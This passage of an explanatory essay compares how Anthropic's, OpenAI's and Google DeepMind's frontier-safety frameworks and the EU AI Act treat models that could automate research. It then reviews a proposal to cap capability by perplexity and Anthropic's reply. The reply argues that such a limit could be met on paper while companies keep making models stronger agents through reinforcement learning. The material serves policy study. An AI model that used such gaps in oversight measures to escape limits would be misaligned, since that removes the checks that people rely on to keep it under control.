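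| EU AI Act, systemic risk | Almost certainly, because of the computing power it needs | Model evaluations, reduction of systemic risks, reports of serious incidents and cybersecurity |

The model's passivity doesn't exempt it from any of these rules. Anthropic's wording covers models that "would be able to" replace the research staff, whether or not they would do so unasked. Waiting for instructions wouldn't stop this model from replacing a whole staff. Staff also decide what to do next, but the model can make that decision when a manager asks it to.

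Once Anthropic's threshold is reached, the company must also obtain a full external review if it publishes a risk report with so many redactions that outsiders can't judge its conclusions. It then promises to delay development when necessary if it has a clear lead over its competitors and can't yet argue that catastrophic risk is under control. In its Charter, OpenAI instead promises to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that is ahead of it.

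In its policy, Anthropic lists stricter measures that it thinks the whole industry should adopt, but says it cannot promise to follow them alone because less careful competitors might then set the pace of AI development. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by the research organisation GovAI, welcomes the new risk reports but points out that they still rely largely on self-reporting. It also warns that other companies could use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

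The response to OpenAI's Critical level is strict but incomplete. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* noted in 2025 that the company had not specified the safeguards this level requires. Someone would also have to decide whether a model that only matches OpenAI's staff at research counts as superhuman. If it doesn't, and progress has not sped up fivefold, the model stays at the High level.

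Requiring a person's approval can change some of the duties. Anthropic's risk reports must cover any internal model the company uses for "large-scale, fully autonomous research". If every experiment needed a person's approval, that clause would not apply, although Anthropic might have to include the model for other reasons. The EU rules also depend on how the company uses the model. If the company never sold it and used it only for its own research, most of the Act's duties would probably not apply, even though concern about that situation is the main reason for the research thresholds.

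The results change more if the model can do only battery research. Anthropic names energy as a field where automated research could be dangerous, but for now it evaluates only AI research. OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's research thresholds also cover only AI research. The EU AI Act exempts systems developed and used solely for scientific research, so a laboratory that built such a system for itself would have no duties under the Act, even if the system chose its own projects.

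Initiative is neither necessary nor sufficient to trigger the research thresholds. The small Qwen model that wrote itself calculators and password generators was more self-directed than the assistant, in that it chose its own tasks, but it lacked the ability to replace even one researcher.

### Limits on measured ability

The company frameworks let each developer decide when to stop. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that keeping control of a model depends partly on developers withholding it at signs of trouble, whether by choice or under obligation. On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed a common standard for holding models back. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* reports that they want AI companies to agree on a series of limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A company would have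 to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Altman and Brockman added that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

The proposal needs a measure of ability, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If *p*₁ to *p*ₙ are the probabilities that the model gave to the *n* words that actually came next, the formula is:

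perplexity = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*)

Suppose a model gives the next four words of a sentence probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/16. Their product is 1/1,024, and the perplexity is about 5.7. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among 5.7 equally likely words. A better model has a lower perplexity, and one that gave every correct word a probability of 1 would score 1.

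Perplexity has some appeal as a basis for an agreement because it is a single number, takes little compute to calculate, and does not require anyone to judge whether a system is general, autonomous or superhuman. It also does not show who sets a system's goals, or whether the system can pursue a goal at all.

Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to work with OpenAI on the idea, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also warned that a limit on perplexity would push companies towards more reinforcement learning.

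This last objection matters most for autonomy. Models learn to predict text mainly in the first stage of training. Developers usually apply reinforcement learning later, rewarding models for results, to teach them to carry out long tasks, recover from mistakes and use tools. A company that had reached the limit could hold its model's perplexity steady and keep making it a better agent. Bengio and colleagues' Scientist AI, which is supposed only to predict and explain, might then have to wait for a safety review, while a model that was worse at predicting but could run a research project alone would not.
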